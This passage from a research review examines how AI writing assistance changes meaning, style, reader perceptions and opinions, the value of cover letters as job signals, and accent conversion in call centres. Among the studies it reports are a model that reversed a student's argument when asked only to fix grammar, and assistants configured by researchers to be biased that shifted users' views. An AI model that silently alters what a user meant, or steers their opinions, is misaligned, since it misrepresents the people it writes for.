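Telling a model to fix only the grammar did not reliably preserve the meaning either. One student wrote that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which no longer supported the conclusion.

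The expert's comments also dealt with claims and evidence, which gave the models some reason to go beyond grammar. But the comments were probably not the main cause, since the models generally changed the originals more without them. A bigger weakness is that embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so a large shift does not prove that the argument changed. The altered sentences are stronger evidence that the argument sometimes changes, though they don't show how often.

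Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that bans AI-generated reviews. Detection software classed 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated. For about 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind, the average score was 4.43 from the AI reviews and 4.13 from the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as "a full point".

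Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on reproducibility. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as the explanation, but not differences between reviewers. For example, someone who breaks the rules to save time may be a more lenient reviewer even without AI.

### Editing AI text back into one's own style

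In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write some texts alone and produce others by editing AI drafts until they sounded right. The texts were of the kinds where personal style matters most, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. The researchers compared them using an embedding designed to capture an author's style.

Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the person's own writing and 0.41 further from AI text. But the edited drafts still resembled AI text far more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing, a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled one another more than the unaided texts did.

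Many of the edits were small, such as changing "assistance" to "help", switching to British spelling or adding religious phrases to a eulogy. Apparent typing errors and unusual punctuation, which polishing would normally remove, also made the text more like the person's own writing.

Participants did not seem to notice the gap that remained. They rated the edited texts as true to their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. They may have missed some of the AI's habits, or the software may count features that people don't consider part of their style. The measure may also overstate the gap, because Baumler and colleagues compared texts written for different purposes, and a person's wedding vows, for example, are a poor guide to how that person would write an apology.

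### How readers judge people who write with AI

Readers may judge AI-assisted writing better than the writer or the software can. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked readers to rate such writing. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version, based on the person's paragraph, bullet points or a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 per cent of the time. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

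The table compares the effect on readers with how acceptable writers said they would find that kind of change. Both columns use scales from 0 to 100.

| Reader's impression | Change with AI | Writers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The text is informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| The text is relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| The writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

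Readers also thought AI-assisted writers were richer, better educated and more likely to be native speakers of English. The nurse from Kerala asked the chatbot to make her sound like a native speaker, and AI assistance multiplied the odds of being judged one by 4.1. If readers judged half the writers to be native speakers from their own paragraphs, they would judge about 80 per cent to be native speakers from the AI versions.

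Ratings moved by about 5 or 6 points on average when the AI polished a person's full paragraph, and by more than 10 when it drafted one from only a rating or bullet points.

The AI also narrowed the differences between writers. People whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. This is homogenisation, but it also benefits people whose writing had put them at a disadvantage.

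AI made writers sound more extreme here but made essays more neutral in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, probably because the models here had the writer's position to work from and argued for it. A chatbot given only a question has no position to argue for, so it tends to present both sides.

Röttger and colleagues call all these changes distortions, but they compared the AI version with the impression readers got from a person's own paragraph, and that impression may have been wrong. When writers preferred the AI version, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. A recruiter who takes the nurse for a native speaker is mistaken about her background, but it would be a worse mistake to take her awkward English for poor thinking.

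These impressions affected how readers behaved. In a game with real money, 802 other readers decided how much of 20p to give a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones. Both effects were larger for paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' impressions more.

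In the earlier illustrative calculation, this is evidence about what a person saves by masking, but not about *k*, the effect on everyone else. Measuring *k* would require testing whether readers who get used to polished letters start judging plain ones more harshly.

### Ownership, voice and opinion

Even if philosophers disagree about when a request is really a person's own, experimenters can ask more specific questions, such as whether people feel that the finished text is theirs and whether writing it changed their minds.

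How people feel about the text depends partly on how they used the AI. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users reported less creativity and much less of their own voice in their essays than people who wrote alone, but were just as satisfied with the results. People who edited AI drafts in Baumler and colleagues' study reported no such loss. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63 per cent of the time. They had already written their own, so they were not just trying to avoid the work.

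The best-known evidence that AI writing assistance can change people's minds comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant and more likely to say afterwards that they held the opinion it argued for.

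*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports an average shift of about half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale.

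Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias did not prevent the change. The researchers' explanation is that people in effect write the biased opinion themselves and then come to believe it. That explanation is incomplete if, as Particle says, people who did not accept the suggestions also changed their opinions.

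In both studies, the researchers told the AI which side to take, so the results show what a company or government could do with an autocomplete tool, not what ordinary tools do. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, which researchers can use to test whether a model favors one side without being told to.

Warnings also failed in a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, who told some of 669 new writers about AI's tendencies, such as making political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited the AI text no more than the others and were just as likely to prefer it. But they arguably made an informed choice to accept some exaggeration in return for a clearer paragraph, which is hard to say of people whose opinions on the death penalty shifted despite a warning.

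### Can better design remove the effect?

Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the AI's exaggeration of writers' positions. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. They then had the model write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it would make a company's product less popular. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59, probably because the writing also seemed less confident and less clear.

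Another approach is to give people a reason to write differently from one another. Jo and Raghavan paid 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

The AI's first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began "I woke up". Participants removed much of that similarity in revision, but final texts written with AI were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. Among AI users, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures, but the difference was not significant in the smaller story experiment. People who wanted the originality bonus kept using the AI, but copied less of its text and wrote slightly worse pitches and stories by the technical standard.

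Rewarding originality could work for a short-story prize, but it would do little for the nurse, who wants her English to go unnoticed.

Using several assistants looks promising as a way to keep writers' ideas diverse, though the evidence is thin. Kumar and colleagues gave some writers both ChatGPT and Claude, with different jobs. For an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity of these writers' ideas was 0.737, almost the same as for people writing alone, and their essays were not significantly worse than those written with one assistant. But the difference in similarity between one assistant and two just missed statistical significance. The experiment also changed the assistants' instructions, not only their number, so a single assistant with better instructions might do equally well. Some people found two assistants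 distracting.

A tool could also learn how each person likes to write. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that saves a user's preferences and past corrections for later messages. In early interviews for the study, one person complained of always having to replace "I hope this message finds you well". Sixteen people tried the finished tool and rated its drafts 5.81 out of 7 for quality, against 4.31 for an ordinary chatbot. The study measured quality and effort, but did not measure whether different users' emails became less alike. Such a tool also needs examples of how the person writes without AI, and these will become rarer if AI edits most of what the person sends.

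Sakai and colleagues suggest that assistants could adapt to a user's cultural style, but warn that guessing that style automatically risks stereotyping. An assistant that added apologies because the user had a Japanese name would be basing its edits on the user's group. Asking the user is safer, though it takes more of their time.

The most drastic idea is to discourage people from accepting suggestions at all. *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) presents a game that penalises players for using words the AI suggests. Only 74 people played it, and the game failed to load for more than half of those who tried. The game is more useful for studying when people give in to a suggestion than as a design for an office email program.

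### What short, paid tasks can show

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were online workers writing things that nobody would use. No boss received the emails, and the details in the wedding vows were invented. The nurse would probably check her application more carefully than a paid participant checks a practice essay, but an employee with forty emails to answer might check them less carefully.

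Kumar and colleagues dropped 41 per cent of the paid online participants they recruited for the writing experiment for failing an attention check or writing too little, and they suspect that many of these were automated programs. Most tasks in these experiments took minutes, so the results can't show whether someone who uses AI for a year starts to write differently without it.

Several of the models are old. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment dates from the time of GPT-3, and the Indian and American writers used GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at correcting grammar without changing the meaning. But if millions of people accept the same style, their writing will become more alike even if that style is excellent. Kumar and colleagues found more similar ideas even with the much newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

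### When resemblance is a harm

Greater similarity is not always bad. Two camera pitches may be alike because both mention the zoom and the available colours, which helps a customer compare them. A similarity score can't distinguish this from a writer replacing Diwali with Christmas.

Similarity does more damage when readers need independent opinions. A conference sends a paper to several reviewers hoping one will notice what another missed. If they all use the same model, the conference may get several versions of one opinion. Similarity can also remove information about the writer. If every letter is fluent, a hospital can no longer judge applicants' English from their letters. That helps a good nurse whom recruiters would have rejected unfairly, but it is a problem if the job requires clear notes about patients.

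It also matters who changes. The similarity score between Indian and American essays might be the same whether both groups changed their writing to meet halfway or only the Indian writers changed theirs. To tell whether one group is giving up its way of writing for the other's, researchers have to compare each group's AI-assisted texts with what both groups write without AI.

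## Published writing and job applications since AI assistance spread

A scientist submitting a paper or a programmer bidding for a contract has more at stake than a volunteer writing a practice essay. Publishers and job sites have hundreds of thousands of texts by such people, and the job sites also record who got the work. But researchers usually can't choose who uses AI, so they mostly compare texts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anything else that changed around then can look like an effect of AI.

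### Are published texts becoming more alike?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, concluded that writing has become more uniform. They studied more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles from the website Patch, and computer science abstracts. They scored each text's complexity, then calculated how much the scores varied among texts each month. Low variance means that most texts are about equally complex.

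In the abstracts, the variance was already falling before ChatGPT, but afterwards it fell nearly three times as fast. In the Reddit stories, the variance showed no clear trend before ChatGPT and fell after it. In the news articles, the variance had been rising slightly, dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and then declined gradually.

Sourati and colleagues also used detection software to estimate how many texts AI had written each month. More AI text predicted lower variance in later months for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test predicted each month from the previous 20, with only 83 months of data.

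The paper's main figure, a 21 to 50 per cent fall in variance, comes from an experiment, not from these trends. The researchers had three AI models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The figure therefore describes what might happen if everyone ran every text through one of those models, and the effect on real writing is probably much smaller.

In a further test, AI rewriting made it harder for software to guess an author's age, gender or politics from a text. The wrong guesses leaned towards older people, men and Democrats, so the rewritten texts may have converged on some people's style more than on others'.

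Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding no evidence that prose at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, had homogenised overall. They analysed 14,262 papers, containing 115.5 million words, from all 44 CHI meetings. Between the three years before 2024 and 2024–2026, the vocabulary within a typical paper became 19 per cent more varied on one measure, while sentence lengths varied as much as before.

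But the variety of words within one paper is weak evidence of how much papers differ from each other, since CHI's authors could all have adopted the same larger vocabulary.

A better test is how often different papers use the same four-word phrases. Kosch and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and compared the first 2,000 words of each. From 2009 to 2020, between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent of the phrases appeared in more than one paper. The share was higher in every year from 2021 to 2025, peaking at 0.45 per cent, then fell to 0.39 per cent in 2026.

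AI probably did not start this small rise. Authors submitted papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020, and the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT. The measure is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the analysis wrongly showed shared phrasing falling in recent years because the researchers had counted the publisher's permission notice, which appeared in far more papers in some years than in others.

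CHI papers did change in other ways. Their reading-ease score fell from 29 in 2021–2023 to 22 in 2024–2026, on a scale where anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The researchers also trained software to date papers using only words such as "of" and "across", which reveal little about the topic. Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, the software picked out the later one 86 per cent of the time. For a similar split at 2014, it succeeded only 58 per cent of the time.

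AI is one possible reason, but CHI also abolished its page limits in 2021 and more than doubled in size over the next five years. The extra length does not explain the longer words, which increased by about the same amount in short papers and long ones. New authors might explain some of the change, since the study did not follow the same people over time.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one measured how much texts differ in complexity and the other mostly measured the words within each paper. They also examined different kinds of writing. An abstract is short and heavily edited, and authors may be more willing to use a chatbot for it than for a whole paper.

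In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) compared messages that the same 2,100 people posted on the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured how closely each person's style resembled the language of the AI era. About 18 per cent of people moved towards that style, 21 per cent moved away from it, and 41 per cent stayed fairly stable. The rest fitted none of these groups.

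The average score on Discord rose by 23 per cent in early 2023, then fell by 18 per cent from its peak, almost back to where it began. Doshi and Li suggest that people started avoiding phrases that sounded like AI. The messages don't show whether that was the reason, and people's style may drift anyway, but an average can stay almost the same while people change in opposite directions.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

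Another way to look for AI's influence is to find words that suddenly become common. Kosch and colleagues describe a 2025 study of millions of biomedical abstracts, in which Kobak and others found that the use of a small set of words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. Kosch and colleagues also cite Liang and others, who analysed more than a million papers and estimated that AI had modified up to 22 per cent of those in computer science by late 2024.

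In CHI papers, the use of "delve" rose ninefold, from 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024. Eleven of 17 words that other researchers had linked to AI at least doubled in frequency, while five ordinary connecting words stayed level or declined. "Delve" was nearly as common in papers that never mentioned language models, so the increase did not come simply from papers quoting chatbots.

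By 2026, "delve" had fallen to 0.06, slightly below its level before ChatGPT, but "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing some of the telltale words. They doubt that authors were removing them, since only some of the words declined. This is weak evidence, because authors would mainly delete the notorious words. Either way, someone who measured AI use by counting "delve" would wrongly conclude that CHI's authors had stopped using AI.

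Kosch and colleagues report that Yakura and others found some of the same words increasing in spontaneous academic talk on podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. Yakura's team used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT from comparison data that followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. This makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation, but it can't show whether speakers learned the words from a chatbot or from colleagues who used one. If they learned them from colleagues, AI can influence the language of people who never use it.

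### Whose style becomes the norm

Developers may train later models on text that people wrote with help from earlier ones. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) modeled mathematically how this could affect a group's writing. In their model, each person's style ends up as a mixture of their preferred style and the chatbot's.

Suppose Mei likes to open 10 per cent of her sentences with a linking word such as "moreover", Tom prefers 50 per cent, and their chatbot uses 40 per cent. If each settles halfway between their own preference and the chatbot's rate, Mei ends up at 25 per cent and Tom at 45, which halves the gap between them from 40 points to 20.

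If the developer keeps retraining the chatbot on what Mei and Tom write, the chatbot settles at 30 per cent, Mei at 20 and Tom at 40. The gap between the two writers is still 20 points, so retraining has moved the shared norm without making them more alike.

The result is more uneven when Mei relies on the chatbot more than Tom does. If she gives it 80 per cent of the weight and Tom gives it 20, the formula puts the chatbot at 42 per cent, Mei at about 36 and Tom at about 48. Mei has moved 26 points from her own preference and Tom has moved 2. Her taste hardly affects the next version of the chatbot because most of what she publishes is already in the chatbot's style.

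A chatbot that learned separately from each user could preserve more of the differences between users. This result is theoretical, and real developers do not simply average their users' texts. But it suggests that the people who use AI most may have the least influence on the style everyone else learns from it.

### A grammar tool for jobseekers

The best evidence of what an individual gains is from before ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment from June and July 2021, in which a large online job market randomly offered half of its new members software that suggested corrections to their spelling, grammar and style. Of the 480,948 people in the experiment, about 195,000 completed a profile that the site approved, which served as their résumé.

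Without the tool, 3.1 per cent of people found work on the site within a month. The tool raised this to about 3.3 per cent, a relative increase of 8 per cent. People with the tool did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so their better writing probably explains the increase.

More than 80 per cent of the jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language. The tool improved their spelling more than that of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but it did not clearly help them more in finding work. Their chance of finding a job rose from about 2.6 to 2.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent in the English-speaking countries. The two gains were similar in relative terms and did not narrow the gap between the groups, though neither estimate is precise.

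Employers may have preferred the corrected résumés because they were easier to understand, or because they took good writing as a sign of ability. In the second case, the tool would have misled employers and they should have been disappointed afterwards, but their ratings don't suggest that they were. On a ten-point scale, they gave an average of 8.84 to workers who had been offered the tool and 8.835 to the others.

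This test isn't very sensitive, however, because only about one in 14 hires in the group with the tool was an extra hire due to it. Those workers could have been noticeably worse without changing the average much. Van Inwegen and colleagues also couldn't measure how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else.

### When everyone can write a good letter

A cover letter written for a particular job can be useful evidence even to an employer who doesn't care about prose, because it shows that the applicant read the advertisement and made an effort. Economists call this a signal, and it works only while good applicants are more willing than bad ones to make that effort.

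In an invented example, 100 people apply for a job and the employer will interview 20. Forty of the applicants could do the job well. Thirty of those 40 write a tailored letter, and so do 10 of the other 60. The employer picks 20 people at random from the 40 who wrote tailored letters, so on average 15 of them could do the job well.

1. One person who would have sent a plain letter gets an AI tool before anyone else. There are now 41 tailored letters, and this person's chance of an interview goes from zero to 49 per cent.
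2. The other applicants get the tool too. All 100 letters are tailored, and everyone's chance is 20 per cent, so the early user has lost more than half of the gain.
3. The employer can no longer learn anything from the letters, and on average only 8 of the 20 people interviewed are able.
4. Nobody can safely stop using the tool, because a plain letter would now stand out as the worst of the 100.

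| Applicants | Number | Chance of interview before AI | Chance when everyone has AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, wrote a tailored letter | 30 | 50% | 20% |
| Able, wrote a plain letter | 10 | 0% | 20% |
| Less able, wrote a tailored letter | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Less able, wrote a plain letter | 50 | 0% | 20% |

The employer and everyone who used to write a good letter unaided are worse off, but 10 able people gain, and they might include someone like the nurse from Kerala.

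Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found signs of this process on Freelancer.com, where programmers worldwide bid for short jobs. They examined 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024 and used a language model to score how closely each letter fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a clearly more tailored letter (by one standard deviation) helped an applicant as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, it helped only as much as lowering the bid by about $15.

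Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to complete the job well. But among letters written with the site's own AI writing tool, the most tailored tended to come from people who had spent the least time.

The site launched that tool in April 2023 for members on certain paid plans. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used the launch to compare people with and without access. Access made letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. It also raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 per cent in relative terms, but this result did not hold up when the researchers checked it.

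The effect on the whole market was clearer. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group were probably written with ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released a much better model, GPT-4, a month before the launch. But employers also seem to have begun to give less weight to tailored letters from people who wrote their own.

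Employers relied more on reputation. The link between a worker's past record on the site and the chance of a reply grew 22 per cent stronger. This may hurt newcomers, who have no record and used to rely on the letter alone. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hires or wages over the following months, so the main effect may have been on who got the jobs.

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information, to estimate how much worse things could get. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than before ChatGPT and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, partly because able workers tended to charge more and lost out when employers chose on price. The real market had not gone that far by 2024, when a tailored letter still had some value.

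The tool in the résumé experiment corrected what people had written about themselves, while the one on Freelancer.com could write the whole letter, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Galdin and Silbert also scored letters for general qualities, including clear English and a professional tone. After controlling for tailoring, they found that employers before ChatGPT would pay no more for these qualities. Correcting an applicant's English may therefore leave the useful part of the signal intact. A modern chatbot can either correct a letter or write it, and the employer can't tell which the applicant asked for.

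### Scientists who write in English as a second language

Scientists with English as a second language seem to use AI heavily. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) states its main finding in its title. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites a study by Lin and Zhu that found significantly more AI-assisted writing among non-native speakers, and warns that AI models steer their text towards American English. If so, these scientists are in Mei's position.

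It is less clear whether AI has narrowed their disadvantage. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers more often had a first author based outside English-speaking countries, and suggests that AI may be lowering a barrier to publication. But the same pattern would appear if these scientists published as many papers as before and used AI for more of them. The paper also notes that access to the best tools is uneven, so AI could create new advantages for some researchers.

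The most direct evidence is discouraging. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study by Kwon and Yang, which found that computer scientists published more after ChatGPT, but the gap between native and non-native English speakers did not close. Native speakers can use AI too, so a tool that helps everyone write faster does not necessarily help the slower group catch up. The résumé experiment had a similar result.

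Counting papers could still miss a benefit. A scientist who publishes two papers a year, as before, but no longer pays an editor or spends weekends correcting articles is better off. A more informative study would follow the same scientists over time and record their editing costs, their rejections and how often reviewers complained about their English. It would also need to ask their first language because, as the same paper points out, a scholar at an American university may have learned English late, while a native speaker may work in a country classified as non-English-speaking. Detection software adds another bias if native speakers are better at removing phrases that reveal AI use.

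If every paper becomes fluent, reviewers will learn less from fluency, but they may not lose much. Good English in a physics paper is weak evidence of good physics, whereas a tailored cover letter was evidence that the applicant had made an effort for that particular job. Scientists who write in a second language could benefit if reviewers stopped treating good English as a sign of good science. But if reviewers relied more on the reputation of the author's university, as employers on Freelancer.com relied more on past reviews, scientists at little-known institutions could lose that benefit.

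The same scientists also have to read other people's papers. The reading-ease score of CHI papers fell by five points between 2025 and 2026, more than it fell between 1982 and 2020. Kosch and colleagues think AI sped up an existing trend towards dense prose, and note that authors could also ask it to make their writing plainer.

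## Accent conversion in call centres

Economists could measure the value of a tailored letter on Freelancer.com because the site recorded who applied and who got a reply. Call centres keep equally detailed records, including how long each call took and often how the customer rated it. But the companies that sell or use accent conversion have mostly published claims about the results rather than data outsiders could check.

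### Sanas and Teleperformance

Sanas, a company in San Jose, California, attracted wide attention in 2022 with software that changes call-centre agents' accents. Its co-founder Shawn Zhang told the Canadian HR Reporter that the idea came from a friend who worked as an agent. Customers complained about the friend's accent, and the complaints went into his performance reviews and lowered his pay. His employer could also have solved this problem by leaving such complaints out of his reviews.

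The software runs on the agent's laptop and usually takes 200 milliseconds. Zhang compares it to noise cancellation, which people don't see as an attempt to hide anything. The comparison is fair if the aim is clarity. But while customers learn little about an agent from a barking dog in the background, they can often tell roughly where the agent comes from by their accent.

TP's *Transforming customer experience with AI-powered speech technology* (2025) announced that the French company Teleperformance (TP), the world's largest call-centre operator, was using "AI accent softening". According to CX Today, the company is introducing Sanas's software, along with noise cancellation, across its Indian call centres. Teleperformance's clients include Apple, Samsung and TikTok. Thomas Mackenbrock, its deputy chief executive, told Bloomberg that Indian agents are sometimes hard to understand and that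 the software would neutralise their accents with "zero latency", which differs slightly from Zhang's claim.

Reports differ on what Teleperformance's $13 million was for. CX Today describes it as payment for introducing the technology, while CXM calls it a "partnership investment". If the money bought a stake in Sanas, Teleperformance has a financial interest in praising the software.

CX Today also reported in 2024 that 12 of the 20 largest customer-service outsourcing companies had partnered with Sanas. This figure doesn't show how many agents use the software, since a partnership could involve anything from a small pilot to thousands of agents.

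### The dispute over Telus

Telus Digital described its use of Tomato.ai in a June 2025 web post, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. The public dispute began almost a year later, when an alliance of three unions representing more than 32,000 Canadian telecoms workers testified to a parliamentary committee.

Roch Leblanc of Unifor told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that overseas agents had demonstrated the software to union members on calls between agents (*Evidence*, 2026). He asked the government to prohibit any use of AI to deceive Canadians. He also wanted customers to know when a company was using AI and to have a right to speak to a human in Canada.

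Leblanc did not name the company, but The Globe and Mail soon reported that it was Telus. Rogers and Bell told the newspaper they would not use such software, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* (2026). MobileSyrup repeated a story from the president of a United Steelworkers local, who had heard from a Telus employee that an overseas agent had laughed while switching their Filipino accent on and off.

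It is less clear whether Telus's own customers ever heard a converted voice. iPhone in Canada reported that the software changed how agents sounded to Canadian customers, but MobileSyrup reported that Telus Digital was using it internally and might not be using it with customers. Telus then told the Canadian HR Reporter that it did not currently use the tool on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada. That statement did not cover earlier calls, or calls that Telus Digital answers for other companies. Nobody has publicly documented a call in which Telus misled one of its Canadian subscribers this way.

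Telus says the software shortens calls and protects staff from harassment. In *How AI-powered speech enhancement is transforming global contact centers*, TELUS Digital also promotes it to clients as a way to open call centres in "previously overlooked locations" and choose from more "cost-effective" ones. The unions fear much the same outcome.

However, companies can move work abroad without accent software. At the same hearing, Corey Mandryk of the United Steelworkers said Rogers had transferred about 400 workers to the Swedish company Ericsson, which later told technicians among them to train people in India to do their jobs. Those technicians maintained the mobile network, so customers' reactions to an accent were probably not an obstacle. They might be in a call centre, and software that removed that obstacle could speed up offshoring. But the software is too new to explain the loss of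 most of the roughly 20,000 telecoms jobs that Leblanc said Canada had lost to automation and offshoring over 10 to 15 years.

### When the agent hears a different accent

Krisp's March 2026 call-centre product changes the customer's accent instead of the agent's. Krisp's chief executive, Davit Baghdasaryan, argued in an announcement carried by Smart Customer Service that agents often work in a second language and hear many accents a day, which tires them. That month, a Contact Center Pipeline interview (2026) about Sanas's software still described changing the customer's accent as a theoretical possibility.

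Suppose a man in Glasgow phones his bank and reaches an agent in Manila who learned American English. He speaks as he always does, and software changes his accent to one closer to what she is used to. Nobody has asked him to play down where he comes from, so Yoshino's objection to covering hardly applies. The software makes listening easier for the agent, who has less power than the bank and perhaps less than the customer.

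Krisp's product spares the speaker from changing, which avoids most of the harm to his dignity. But as with other listener-side conversion, the agent gets no practice, so after a thousand such calls she may be no better at understanding Glaswegians. Accommodation would usually make her better at it. The man will have the same trouble as before if he calls a company without the software.

Practice also makes more sense for agents than for other listeners, because the bank pays them and they hear the same accents every day. If a thousand agents each practised for seven minutes, it would take less than 120 hours in total. Krisp's software could still help new agents on their first calls, particularly if they could switch to the original voice when they wanted and rely less on the converted voice as they improved.

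Hearing the original would also help agents catch mistakes. If the software turned "fifteen" into "fifty", the customer would think the agent had got the number wrong.

### What the companies claim

The four companies say that accent conversion improves calls in similar ways.

| Company | Calls | Customers | Agents | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanas | Shorter, with fewer hang-ups and transfers | More satisfied | More satisfied, including many early sceptics | Higher "call closure rates" |
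| Teleperformance | Shorter | More satisfied | – | – |
| Telus Digital | Shorter, with more problems solved first time | More satisfied | More confident and less likely to leave | More sales and larger orders possible |
| Krisp, converting the customer's accent | Shorter | More satisfied | Less mental effort | – |

None of them gave figures to support these claims. They may be right, since large operators would probably not keep paying for software that made calls worse. But it is hard to tell from their accounts how much of any improvement comes from changing the accent.

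Telus Digital illustrates the benefits with an imaginary customer asking about a delivery. At a call centre without the technology, the customer faces background noise, a poor connection and a distracted agent. At one that has it, the noise is gone and every word is clear. The agent's accent is not a factor in either call. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, told the Canadian HR Reporter that people often blame an accent for problems caused by a bad line. Teleperformance and Telus Digital both combine accent conversion with noise removal, so comparing calls before and after they introduced the software would not show which of the two had helped.

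A better test would remove noise from every call and add accent conversion to a random selection of them. Each agent would take both kinds of call, so differences between agents would not distort the result, and customers would not know which kind they were on.

Such a trial could be quick. Suppose calls last eight minutes on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes, and conversion saves 15 seconds. By a common rule of thumb, the trial would need about 16 × (6 ÷ 0.25)² = 9,216 calls of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A centre with 200 agents, each taking 40 calls a day, would handle both sets in under three days. Zhang says Sanas typically starts a new client with a 30-day pilot, which would be more than long enough.

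Average call length can mislead even in a randomised trial. Suppose that without conversion, 10 in 100 customers hang up in frustration after two minutes and the other 90 finish in nine, for an average of 8.3 minutes. If conversion stopped the hang-ups and every call took 8.5 minutes, the average would rise even though customers were better off. The trial should also count hang-ups, transfers, repeat calls within a week, and errors in names and numbers. Satisfaction scores are less reliable because many customers never fill in the survey.

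Stress and resignations build up over time, so measuring the software's effect on them would require assigning whole teams to work with or without it for months. Outside researchers would also need the right to publish the results, even if unfavourable. No independent trial of this kind in a working call centre appears to have been published.

### Relief from abuse, and its price

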